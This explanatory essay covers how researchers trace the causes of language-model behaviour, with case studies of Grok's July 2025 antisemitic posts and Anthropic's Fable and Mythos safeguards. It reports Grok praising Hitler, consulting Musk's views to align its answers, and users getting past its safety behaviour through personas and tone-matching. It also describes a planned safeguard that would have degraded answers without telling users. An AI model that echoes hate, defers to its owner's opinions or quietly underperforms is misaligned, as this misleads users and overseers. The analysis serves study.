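# What inspection methods can reveal about the causes of a trained model's behaviour

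## The parts of a deployed model and three senses of "cause"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies build around such models. Now and then an assistant refuses a harmless request, flatters its user or keeps returning to an odd phrase, and people want to know why. They cannot look up the reason in the program, because no programmer wrote the behaviour into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a research survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that people who design the training procedure specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

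Inspection methods try to fill that gap. Black-box methods use only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box methods also read or change the numbers inside it, and the field that specialises in this is called mechanistic interpretability. With either kind of method, an investigator faces two difficulties before the first experiment. More than one part of the product could produce the same refusal, and "what caused this?" has more than one meaning.

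### From pretraining to product

The central part of the product is its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. The developer starts with random weights and a very large collection of text. In *pretraining*, the program takes a stretch of that text, split into short pieces called tokens, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts its weights slightly so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights approximate how text tends to continue. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the weights stay fixed while people use the product, so a conversation does not change them, although a company may save conversation logs and train on them later.

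A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave much like an assistant. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it, which means training it further and so changing its weights. They can train it on example instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to reproduce those responses. They can also train it with rewards, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people judge the model's answers, their preferences are turned into a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, the score applies to the whole answer rather than to the property that earned it, so training can also reinforce habits that nobody intended.

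Both kinds of fine-tuning update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model. One of Lin's six misconceptions is that fine-tuning only adds a removable layer of politeness to a neutral model. The model was not neutral before fine-tuning either, since the pretraining text already carried its writers' norms and omissions. One sign that everything shares the same weights is that narrow training can change behaviour outside its target. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues study cases in which fine-tuning on one political topic also shifts a model's stance on others.

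Lin's point is easy to overstate, though. A company that kept a copy of the earlier weights can go back to it, but it loses everything else that fine-tuning taught the model. Outsiders who have the weights can also retrain or edit them, as independent groups did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But nobody can recover the original weights by switching something off in the tuned ones.

An *adapter* comes closer to the detachable part that people imagine. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which the program combines with the originals when it runs. While the adapter is in its own file, the owner can load it or leave it out. Once the owner merges it into the original weights, the two become one set of numbers, and the owner needs a copy of either the originals or the adapter to separate them.

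The remaining components are outside the weights and do not change them. A *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message. The model receives it as text, in the same stream as the user's message, and the user often cannot see it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such hidden text can mislead. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", and OpenAI responded by quietly appending words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the weights remained. Anyone who judged by the pictures would have wrongly attributed the change to the weights.

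An *external classifier* is a separate program that reads inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them. When it blocks an answer, the user may get a stock refusal that the main model did not write. Many classifiers are themselves trained models, so every question about causes can also be asked about them.

Real products also contain search tools, stored notes about the user, and a rule for picking one token from the calculated probabilities. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which retrieval (fetching documents and placing them in the input) improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent over the same model without it. The picking rule usually involves chance, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Investigators therefore usually need to explain a *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, rather than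 a single reply, and they measure it as a rate over many samples.

### Origin, mechanism and trigger

Suppose a user asks an assistant which household cleaners should never be mixed, and the assistant refuses to answer. Suppose also that investigators can rule out the external classifier from the company's records, so the main model wrote the refusal. Three investigators could each explain the refusal with little overlap in their findings.

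One of them can use only the chat window. She rewords the question one phrase at a time, collects a hundred answers to each version, and finds that the model almost never refuses once she removes the word "mix". She has found the *trigger*, the part of the present input that sets off the behaviour. She can now predict which questions the model will refuse, but she cannot tell how the word leads to a refusal or why the model has this tendency.

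Her colleague has the weights. He finds a pattern of internal numbers that rises before refusals, and when he suppresses it, the model lists dangerous combinations. This is evidence about the *internal mechanism*, the computation inside the model through which a disposition affects its behaviour. The pattern could have come from fine-tuning examples, a reward or pretraining, and he cannot tell which from this experiment. He also cannot tell whether "mix" or another word raised the pattern.

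The third investigator works for the developer and has the training data. She removes a batch of ratings in which people had marked down every answer about chemicals, retrains the model, and sees refusals fall. Her result is evidence about the *training origin*, the data, reward or training step that produced the disposition. She may never examine the model's internal numbers or learn which word in the question mattered.

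Biderman and colleagues make much the same distinction, between why a model did something on a given input and why it developed the behaviour. They consider the second question more scientific and the first useful mainly for purposes such as product assurance and compliance. That ranking depends on the purpose, since an operator whose assistant is turning customers away needs to know what triggers the behaviour. But there is good reason not to infer a behaviour's history from the finished model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows language models through a stretch of training in which they do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. During that stretch, copying the repeated name already hurts performance, while the suppression that later supports correct answers is still weak. The final model shows mostly the suppression and hardly any trace of the earlier balance between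 the two. Knowing where a behaviour came from also does not establish how the finished model produces it, because the parts of a network that carry out a procedure can change during training while the procedure itself persists, as Barez and colleagues note.

Access to a model often determines which of the questions researchers can answer. Fortune (2026) reports that in an experiment from *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, a model given extra training on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text described China as democratic, where the baseline model had called it an autocracy. This is direct evidence that such text can be the origin of such answers. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on the closed systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they asked those systems the same political questions in Chinese and in English, which tests language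 as a trigger. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time. This result is consistent with the idea that Chinese-language training text influenced Claude, but also with other training histories.

Even "training origin" is ambiguous when someone tries to compute it. *Training-data attribution* means estimating which training examples contributed to a behaviour, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on what the method holds fixed. One approach estimates each example's average contribution across hypothetical training runs with the data reshuffled. Another estimates each example's contribution to this particular model in its actual training run. The answers can differ because text that comes late in training has more influence than text that comes early, and Biderman and colleagues criticise published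 work for often confusing the two.

### Reading and changing the inside of a model

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They are new for every token, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. In a transformer, the design behind today's assistants, each token's representation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The total at any layer is the token's starting representation plus everything the layers have added so far, so we can ask what one layer contributed.

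A *feature* is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. If a layer holds *d* numbers per token, each token is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers work with directions because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. The term "feature" has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues allow features that are not straight directions, but require that a feature affect behaviour. They add that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

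A *sparse autoencoder* is a trained tool that splits activations into many features, few of them active at a time. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from the nonzero entries. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ·Ω(*z*), where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises too much activity in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, people or other models label each feature by guessing what the texts that activate it most have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that this approach assumes the tool recovers the model's own features and not some arbitrary rotation of them.

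*Steering* means adding or removing a feature during a run to see how the output changes. In the simplest case the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the strength. A common way to get *v* is to take the average activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not.

*Ablation* means removing one element and measuring the difference. One can simply delete a line of the system prompt, but removing a feature is less clearly defined because some value has to take its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists some options: zero, the feature's average value over other inputs, or its value on a contrasting input. Zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral value for the network.

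### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

Causal claims are usually graded on a scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. In seeing, we ask what a symptom tells us about the disease. In doing, we ask whether taking aspirin will make a headache go away. In imagining, we ask about a case that is already over, for example whether yesterday's headache would have passed without the aspirin.

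Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply the scale to refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Let *h* stand for the activations at some layer and *y* for whether the model refuses.

- **Correlation.** The researcher finds that *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*): knowing the activations helps to predict a refusal. It follows that one can read refusal off this layer. It does not follow that the layer produces it, since some earlier computation may influence both.
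- **Intervention.** The researcher sets the activations to a chosen value *h̃* and compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with the normal rate. The "do" marks that someone fixed the value and did not wait for it to occur. If the rate moves, then changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. Whether the effect survives new kinds of prompts is a separate matter, and so is whether this is the only route to a refusal.
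- **Counterfactual.** For one recorded prompt that the model wrongly answered, the researcher asks which change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that single run.

In medicine the counterfactual can't be observed, because no patient can both take the aspirin and not take it. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt again, with the same random choices, and change one thing, but must also specify what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem when replacing activations really answers a counterfactual question. If the researcher alters layer 10, for instance, layers 11 and up could all be recomputed, or some of them could keep their earlier values, and these choices define different counterfactuals.

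The same three senses of "cause" apply outside the network. If complaints about refusals begin in the week a new system prompt is introduced, the two are correlated. Deleting the prompt and sampling again is an intervention, and it is easy to do. Whether a particular customer would have got an answer without the prompt is a counterfactual question, which is hard to answer because tokens are chosen partly by chance.

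Researchers do not always distinguish between the grades. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the count measures ambiguous language more than wrong results.

### Necessity and sufficiency

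An element is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and *sufficient* if adding it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, and steering tests sufficiency. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) is a clean example of both tests. It deletes features from inputs that already have a signal to see whether the signal collapses, and injects them into neutral inputs to see whether the signal arises.

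Tests of necessity and sufficiency can both mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that networks often have backup routes, so a model may use a feature and still behave the same when researchers remove it. They also describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed the model's answer by activating a route that had been dormant. The edit was sufficient for the new answer but didn't show how the model normally arrives at one. Necessity and sufficiency therefore hold relative to the inputs and interventions tested. Explanations are also usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

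Researchers also differ on what "necessary" should mean. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim about a specific input. Barez and colleagues average over many inputs, scoring necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. The average is the more natural choice for a disposition, which is itself a rate.

Rates bring out a problem that single refusals hide. Take a company that fine-tunes a model, adds a system prompt, and then finds an unwanted behaviour in 60 per cent of answers. It still has the original weights, so it can test every combination. **All figures here are invented.**

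| Share of answers with the behaviour (invented) | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2% | 5% |
| Tuned weights | 10% | 60% |

The prompt raises the rate of the behaviour by 3 percentage points with the original weights (from 2 to 5 per cent) and by 50 points with the tuned weights (from 10 to 60 per cent). Fine-tuning raises the rate by 8 points without the prompt and by 55 with it. If the two effects added, the prompt and fine-tuning together would give a rate of 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 per cent. If they multiplied, the rate would be 25 per cent, because the prompt raises the original rate by a factor of 2.5 and fine-tuning raises it by a factor of 5. The remaining points come from the combination of the two, and neither has a fixed share of the effect.

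Necessity and sufficiency describe the table better than shares do. The score that Barez and colleagues use for parts of a network, applied here to parts of a product, is 1 − 10/60, or 0.83, for the prompt and 1 − 5/60, or 0.92, for the tuning. Both are close to necessary for the high rate, and either alone produces only a small fraction of it. Two teams can therefore each run a sound experiment and blame different causes. A team that deletes the prompt sees the rate fall by 50 points and blames the prompt, while a team that restores the old weights sees it fall by 55 points and blames the tuning. The two effects sum to 105 points, which is more than the whole rise of 58 points, from 2 to 60 per cent.

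The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total by averaging each component's effect over both orders of adding the components. It assigns 26.5 points to the prompt and 31.5 to the tuning. But editing the prompt would not produce a 26.5-point change in any version of the product. An owner who wants to know what an edit will do needs the row of the table for the weights in use.

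The number of samples also matters. With a hundred answers per cell, the difference between 2 and 5 per cent is three answers. Its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance could easily account for it. The jump from 10 to 60 per cent would be clear with far fewer answers.

Lin recommends this type of comparison for fine-tuning, with the base model tested against the tuned one while the external filters stay the same. The comparison requires access to both sets of weights and the ability to switch the prompt on and off. A customer of the finished product can observe only the bottom right-hand cell.

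## Grok, July 2025: a cause found in the written instructions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI blamed a day of antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok, on a few lines of written instructions. As Grok's owner, xAI could test this by deleting lines from the system prompt and sampling the answers again. It published its conclusion without the measurements, and it described the cause as independent of the language model, which such a test cannot establish.

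### Sixteen hours on X

Grok replies in public to people who tag it on the social network X, which Musk also owns. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. According to xAI's later account, the company updated some code that runs before the bot does at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The posts that made the news appeared the next day. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange that began after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok answered that people with surnames like that often turned up in "extreme leftist activism", and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 pm, roughly sixteen hours after the update.

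Three explanations followed within four days. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's own account blamed "an earlier model iteration". A chatbot generates statements about its own faults in the same way as its other output, and this one conflicts with xAI's later explanation. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Overnight on 11–12 July, xAI posted an apology and a technical account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) largely reproduces. According to xAI, the update had revived deprecated code, which added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok normally received.

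The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* has a copy of the whole thread, including the added list of eleven lines. Some lines look harmless, such as the instructions to answer in the language of the post and to leave out links. Another describes Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of approval. xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which lines mattered.

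### How prompt ablation works

The investigator collects inputs that trigger the behaviour, here posts and threads to which Grok had replied badly. She runs each one many times with the full prompt and measures the share of bad replies. She then deletes one line from the prompt, keeps the weights and inputs the same, and measures again. If the rate is *r* with the full prompt and *r*₋ᵢ without line *i*, the line's effect is *r* − *r*₋ᵢ. She puts the line back and repeats the test with the next one.

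*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) contains a small worked example. The prompt was an arithmetic problem about people assembling a puzzle, and the model answered 1 in all five samples. The researchers removed three parts of the prompt in turn and counted how often the answer changed:

| Part removed | Five new answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
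| Requirement to convert units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to report a smaller value than calculated | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The unit conversion clearly matters. With five samples each, nobody could tell the first part from the third.

The third part also appears to do nothing, but the second row contains a 30 among the 60s. In that run, with the conversion gone, the model followed the instruction to report a smaller value. So a line can have an effect in one version of a prompt and no visible effect in another. Prompts can also have backup routes, as networks do. If two lines are each enough to produce a behaviour, deleting either one alone leaves the behaviour in place, so neither appears to be a cause. An investigator can guard against this by deleting lines in groups, or by adding single lines to a clean prompt, but the number of versions to test grows quickly. Deleting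 Grok's eleven lines one at a time takes twelve versions, counting the full prompt, while testing every combination takes 2¹¹, or 2,048.

### The lines that xAI blamed

xAI named three "operative lines". One gave permission to offend: it told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were about fitting in. Grok was to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, hate speech included. On this account the earlier posts in the thread were the trigger, and the instructions made Grok respond to it badly.

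That fits the Steinberg exchange, where users supplied both the provocation and the leading question, but it fits less well with Engadget's observation that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

Some outside evidence suggests that matching a user's tone was a weak point in Grok. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million tweets from conversations with the bot between March and early October 2025. They found that users got past its safety behaviour by giving it a persona or drawing it into their own tone, without any elaborate attack. The tweets span seven months and several system prompts, so the weakness was probably not limited to the sixteen hours. The tweets cannot show whether it came from the weights or from the other prompts.

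After finding the three lines, xAI deleted the whole added list and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's misbehaviour. Replaying the triggers is the right way to check a repair, but xAI gave no rates or sample sizes and did not say whether each line was necessary or only the three together. Because xAI also rebuilt the surrounding system at the same time, the recovery is evidence only that something in the old code path was to blame. The evidence for these three lines in particular comes from ablations that only xAI has seen.

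### The other change, made in public

xAI had also changed Grok's instructions openly a few days before. Over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek recounts from reporting by The Verge, it added lines to its published system prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the second of these on Tuesday 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On the day of the posts, then, Grok may have had two sets of instructions pushing in the same direction, and xAI withdrew both.

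The programmer Simon Willison, who follows system prompts closely, at first suspected the lines in the public prompt. After xAI posted its thread, he pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Its absence would be expected if old code had added the line without anyone noticing, but it also means that outsiders must rely on xAI's account of the text.

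Later events are slight evidence that the public line was not enough to cause the behaviour by itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, as long as empirical evidence backed them. No comparable outbreak seems to have followed. But Musk had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the weights were different by then. xAI could have settled the matter by reporting its ablations with and without the public line.

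xAI had started publishing its prompts because of an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised edit of the prompt and promised to put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Staff updated the collection by hand, however, and it consists of templates. Text that another program adds when the bot runs need not appear in them. Outsiders could date the public edits and rerun the published prompts on Grok. They could not see the full text that the model received on 8 July.

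### Was the cause independent of the language model?

xAI's claim is plausible in one sense. The change began with a code update, so retraining isn't needed to explain it. xAI also said that no other service using its Grok models was affected. If that is right, the same or similar weights behaved acceptably without the added lines.

The claim is wrong if it means that the weights contributed nothing. xAI's ablations show at most that the lines were necessary given those weights. xAI compared two cells in the same row of the two-by-two table of prompts and weights, varying the prompt but not the weights. The lines could have had a much smaller effect, or none, on a model with different training.

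At the time, several people suspected that the cause lay in Grok's weights. Solomon Messing of New York University said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. But he said this before xAI's thread, and he was discussing the public line, which is much milder than the eleven added ones. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports two more theories. One is that xAI had trained Grok on the "divisive facts" that Musk had asked X users to send him in June. The other is that the bot on X was already Grok 4, launched quietly before its announcement. Both are guesses from the bot's behaviour, which a prompt could also have shaped.

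In a comment that Willison quotes, the software developer Ian Bicking raised an objection that applies even if xAI's explanation is correct. He argued that a prompt edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one did this to Grok, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. His claim concerns the missing row of the table, and anyone could test it by giving the eleven lines and the offending threads to several models and comparing the rates. No one appears to have published such a test.

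The closest results support part of his argument. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same ideological cues to several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and scored them on a political questionnaire. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction, but by different amounts, and larger models were generally more responsive. However, a shift in questionnaire answers is much less extreme than praise of Hitler.

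The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. These results are good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, and did so unevenly. The questions did not cover the antisemitic posts, so the results provide little evidence about them.

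The missing test has since become harder to run on Grok itself. Willison relays a notice that xAI would withdraw Grok 3 and the July 2025 version of Grok 4 from its API on 15 May 2026. Publishing the weights would solve this. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights, but there is no sign that it has.

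### Grok 4 and Musk's views

Grok 4 had a different problem, which no instruction had called for but which xAI used instructions to suppress. Users noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's views when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning log.

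A fairly narrow range of questions triggered Grok's searches for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that changing "Who do you" to "Who should one" produced a longer answer that drew on a range of sources, and that a question about the best mango did not trigger a search for his views. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok consulted Musk's views on certain questions but not on most.

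The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison guessed that the model treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. In a similar explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. Both accounts rely on the reasoning log, which the model writes before answering and which may not fully record how it reached the answer.

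The prompt may still have played a part. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all "stakeholders", and Read notes that the model's reasoning seemed to include Musk among them. Deleting that word and sampling again would have been an easy ablation.

By 15 July xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the previous week's jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name, so xAI also added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

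These lines acted as an override, but the tendency they were meant to suppress stayed in the weights. xAI acknowledged this in a note of 13 July, which said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A successful override is therefore poor evidence of where a behaviour came from. If the Musk searches had stopped on 15 July, someone who saw only the dates could have concluded that a bad prompt had caused them. OpenAI later used the same kind of override when it told its coding tool not to bring up goblins.

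### Reading, editing and publishing instructions

An owner can read the instructions as ordinary text, change them without retraining the model, and restore the old version if the change goes wrong. xAI investigated, switched off and repaired Grok within days, and the edits took far less time. Because instructions are so easy to change, a single employee could insert the South Africa text in May, and forgotten code could change the bot's behaviour overnight. An owner therefore needs to record the complete text the model receives as well as the file that staff edit.

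Outsiders who want to inspect a system prompt depend on what the model's owner publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed only Anthropic and xAI as publishing system prompts for their leading products as of November 2025. Anthropic's published prompts covered its Claude apps but not its API, and left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

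xAI seems to have let its collection lapse. At the end of May 2026 it was still public, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatically generated listing, gave the last change as six months old and marked the project inactive. In April 2026 Willison was already calling Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products. xAI did release the code of its programming assistant Grok Build in July 2026, and Willison found that tool's system prompt in it. The release does not cover the instructions of the bot on X.

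## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model under different external classifiers

Anthropic sells one language model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is limited to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The company calls them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" in its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The pair is therefore a natural experiment, because if the weights are identical, any difference in behaviour larger than chance must come from something outside the weights.

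Many of the useful measurements concern an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair, a test report, says that those two also share their weights. Outsiders cannot compare the files, so they have to rely on Anthropic's statement and on how closely the two models' scores agree where the safeguards play no part.

### What Fable adds, and what happens when it fires

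In June Anthropic gave Fable new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier AI models. It provided Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

The September arrangement is more complicated. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, customers in one verification programme get Mythos 5.1 with looser life-science safeguards, and a second programme will soon loosen the cybersecurity safeguards. Elsewhere the card uses "Mythos 5.1" to mean the model with no safeguards. Anyone comparing results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore has to check which configuration Anthropic used in each test.

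When one of Fable's classifiers fires in the web, desktop or mobile apps, the request passes automatically to a less capable model, Claude Opus, and the app tells the user which model handled it. In the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the model, the request is blocked by default and gets no answer, though developers can opt in to the same fallback. In its tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and requests about biology or AI research to the newer Opus 5.

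Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates the case when it explains the choice by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. When Anthropic tested the models on writing attacks against known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 per cent of trials, compared with 88.4 per cent for Mythos 5.

### What the scores show

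With fallback in place, some of "Fable's" answers come from a model with different weights. The effect is visible in the June scores, where Fable ran with its safeguards on:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
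| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

In the first three rows, Fable and Mythos score almost the same, as expected with identical weights and classifiers that seldom fire. These rows serve as a check on the experiment. In the last row, Fable scores 3.7 points lower than Mythos, and Anthropic reports that 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8.

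Fallback is the obvious explanation for the gap, though a simple estimate of its effect is too small to account for all of it. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos on this test. If the classifiers had picked a random 20.9% of the trials and Opus had done them from the start, Fable would have lost about 0.209 × 5.3, or 1.1 points. The actual loss could be larger because the classifiers select tasks on which Opus is especially weak, or because changing models mid-task hurts performance. It could also be partly chance. Each score averages 445 trials, and if we treat them as independent passes and fails, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

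The classifiers flag almost every attempt at tests of hacking skill. On ExploitBench, where a model must build attacks on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in this field and published no separate Fable scores for it. That is a reasonable inference, but the flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so in the product the stronger model would do the opening part of the work before Opus took over.

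### Did anything else differ?

A natural experiment fails if something else changes along with the variable being studied. Here, the system prompt is the most likely confounder, because Claude's apps add one and the API does not.

A reader of the September card could wrongly credit Fable's extra classifiers with an improvement measured while they were switched off. Anthropic ran every test in the chapter on harmful requests without the additional safeguards, so Fable and Mythos were identical there. Where the chapter distinguishes the names, "Mythos 5.1" means the API with no system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the claude.ai site with one. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests on the API and to 99.53 per cent on claude.ai. The system prompt is the only difference between the two that Anthropic names.

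Read correctly, the comparison is a good test of the instructions. They cut the rate of harmful responses from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent, a factor of about eleven. They also slightly increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests, from none on the API to 0.34 per cent on claude.ai.

The June pair had a second problem for about two days. Anthropic's first version of the safeguard for AI development was designed to limit Fable's effectiveness without blocking requests or switching models. Willison (2026) quotes the original card, which said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would work by modifying the prompt, by steering vectors, or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes adapters. All of these change what the main model computes. On requests about AI development, Fable and Mythos could therefore differ in their instructions, activations or effective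 weights, and a customer would have seen only a poorer answer.

Willison reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic told WIRED it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June the company had changed the card to describe an ordinary fallback to Opus. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude towards, includes a commitment that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the silent version plausibly broke this commitment. The silence also matters to anyone studying the model, because without the company's disclosure, investigators would probably have attributed the weak answers to the weights.

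A later comparison, of the 5.1 pair, ran both products with safeguards on. Anthropic had another AI model probe each product in about 720 simulated investigations. Mythos, which kept every classifier except the cybersecurity ones, was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking. Anthropic attributes this to the missing classifiers, which is probably right, but the set-ups also differed in that Fable could fall back to Opus, while Mythos could only be stopped. Fallback also made a few of Fable's other scores slightly worse, because Opus behaved less well in some respects than the model it replaced.

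### How to build a classifier

*Constitutional classifiers*, the design behind these safeguards, start from rules that developers write in ordinary language, stating which content within a subject to allow and which to block. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds. The developers train a separate model on these labelled examples to give each new conversation a score *s* for how likely it is to break the rules. The system blocks the conversation when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*.

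For Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic expanded a collection of exchanges that violated its rules. It then added attacks generated by its own automated testers and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

Lowering the threshold *t* catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers can set *t* by running the classifier on ordinary conversations and adjusting the threshold until the classifier blocks a chosen share of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor design, compares systems that were each set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

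Even a low false-positive rate can make most blocks mistaken, because harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest will stop 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten blocks are errors, so a block is weak evidence about the person who asked.

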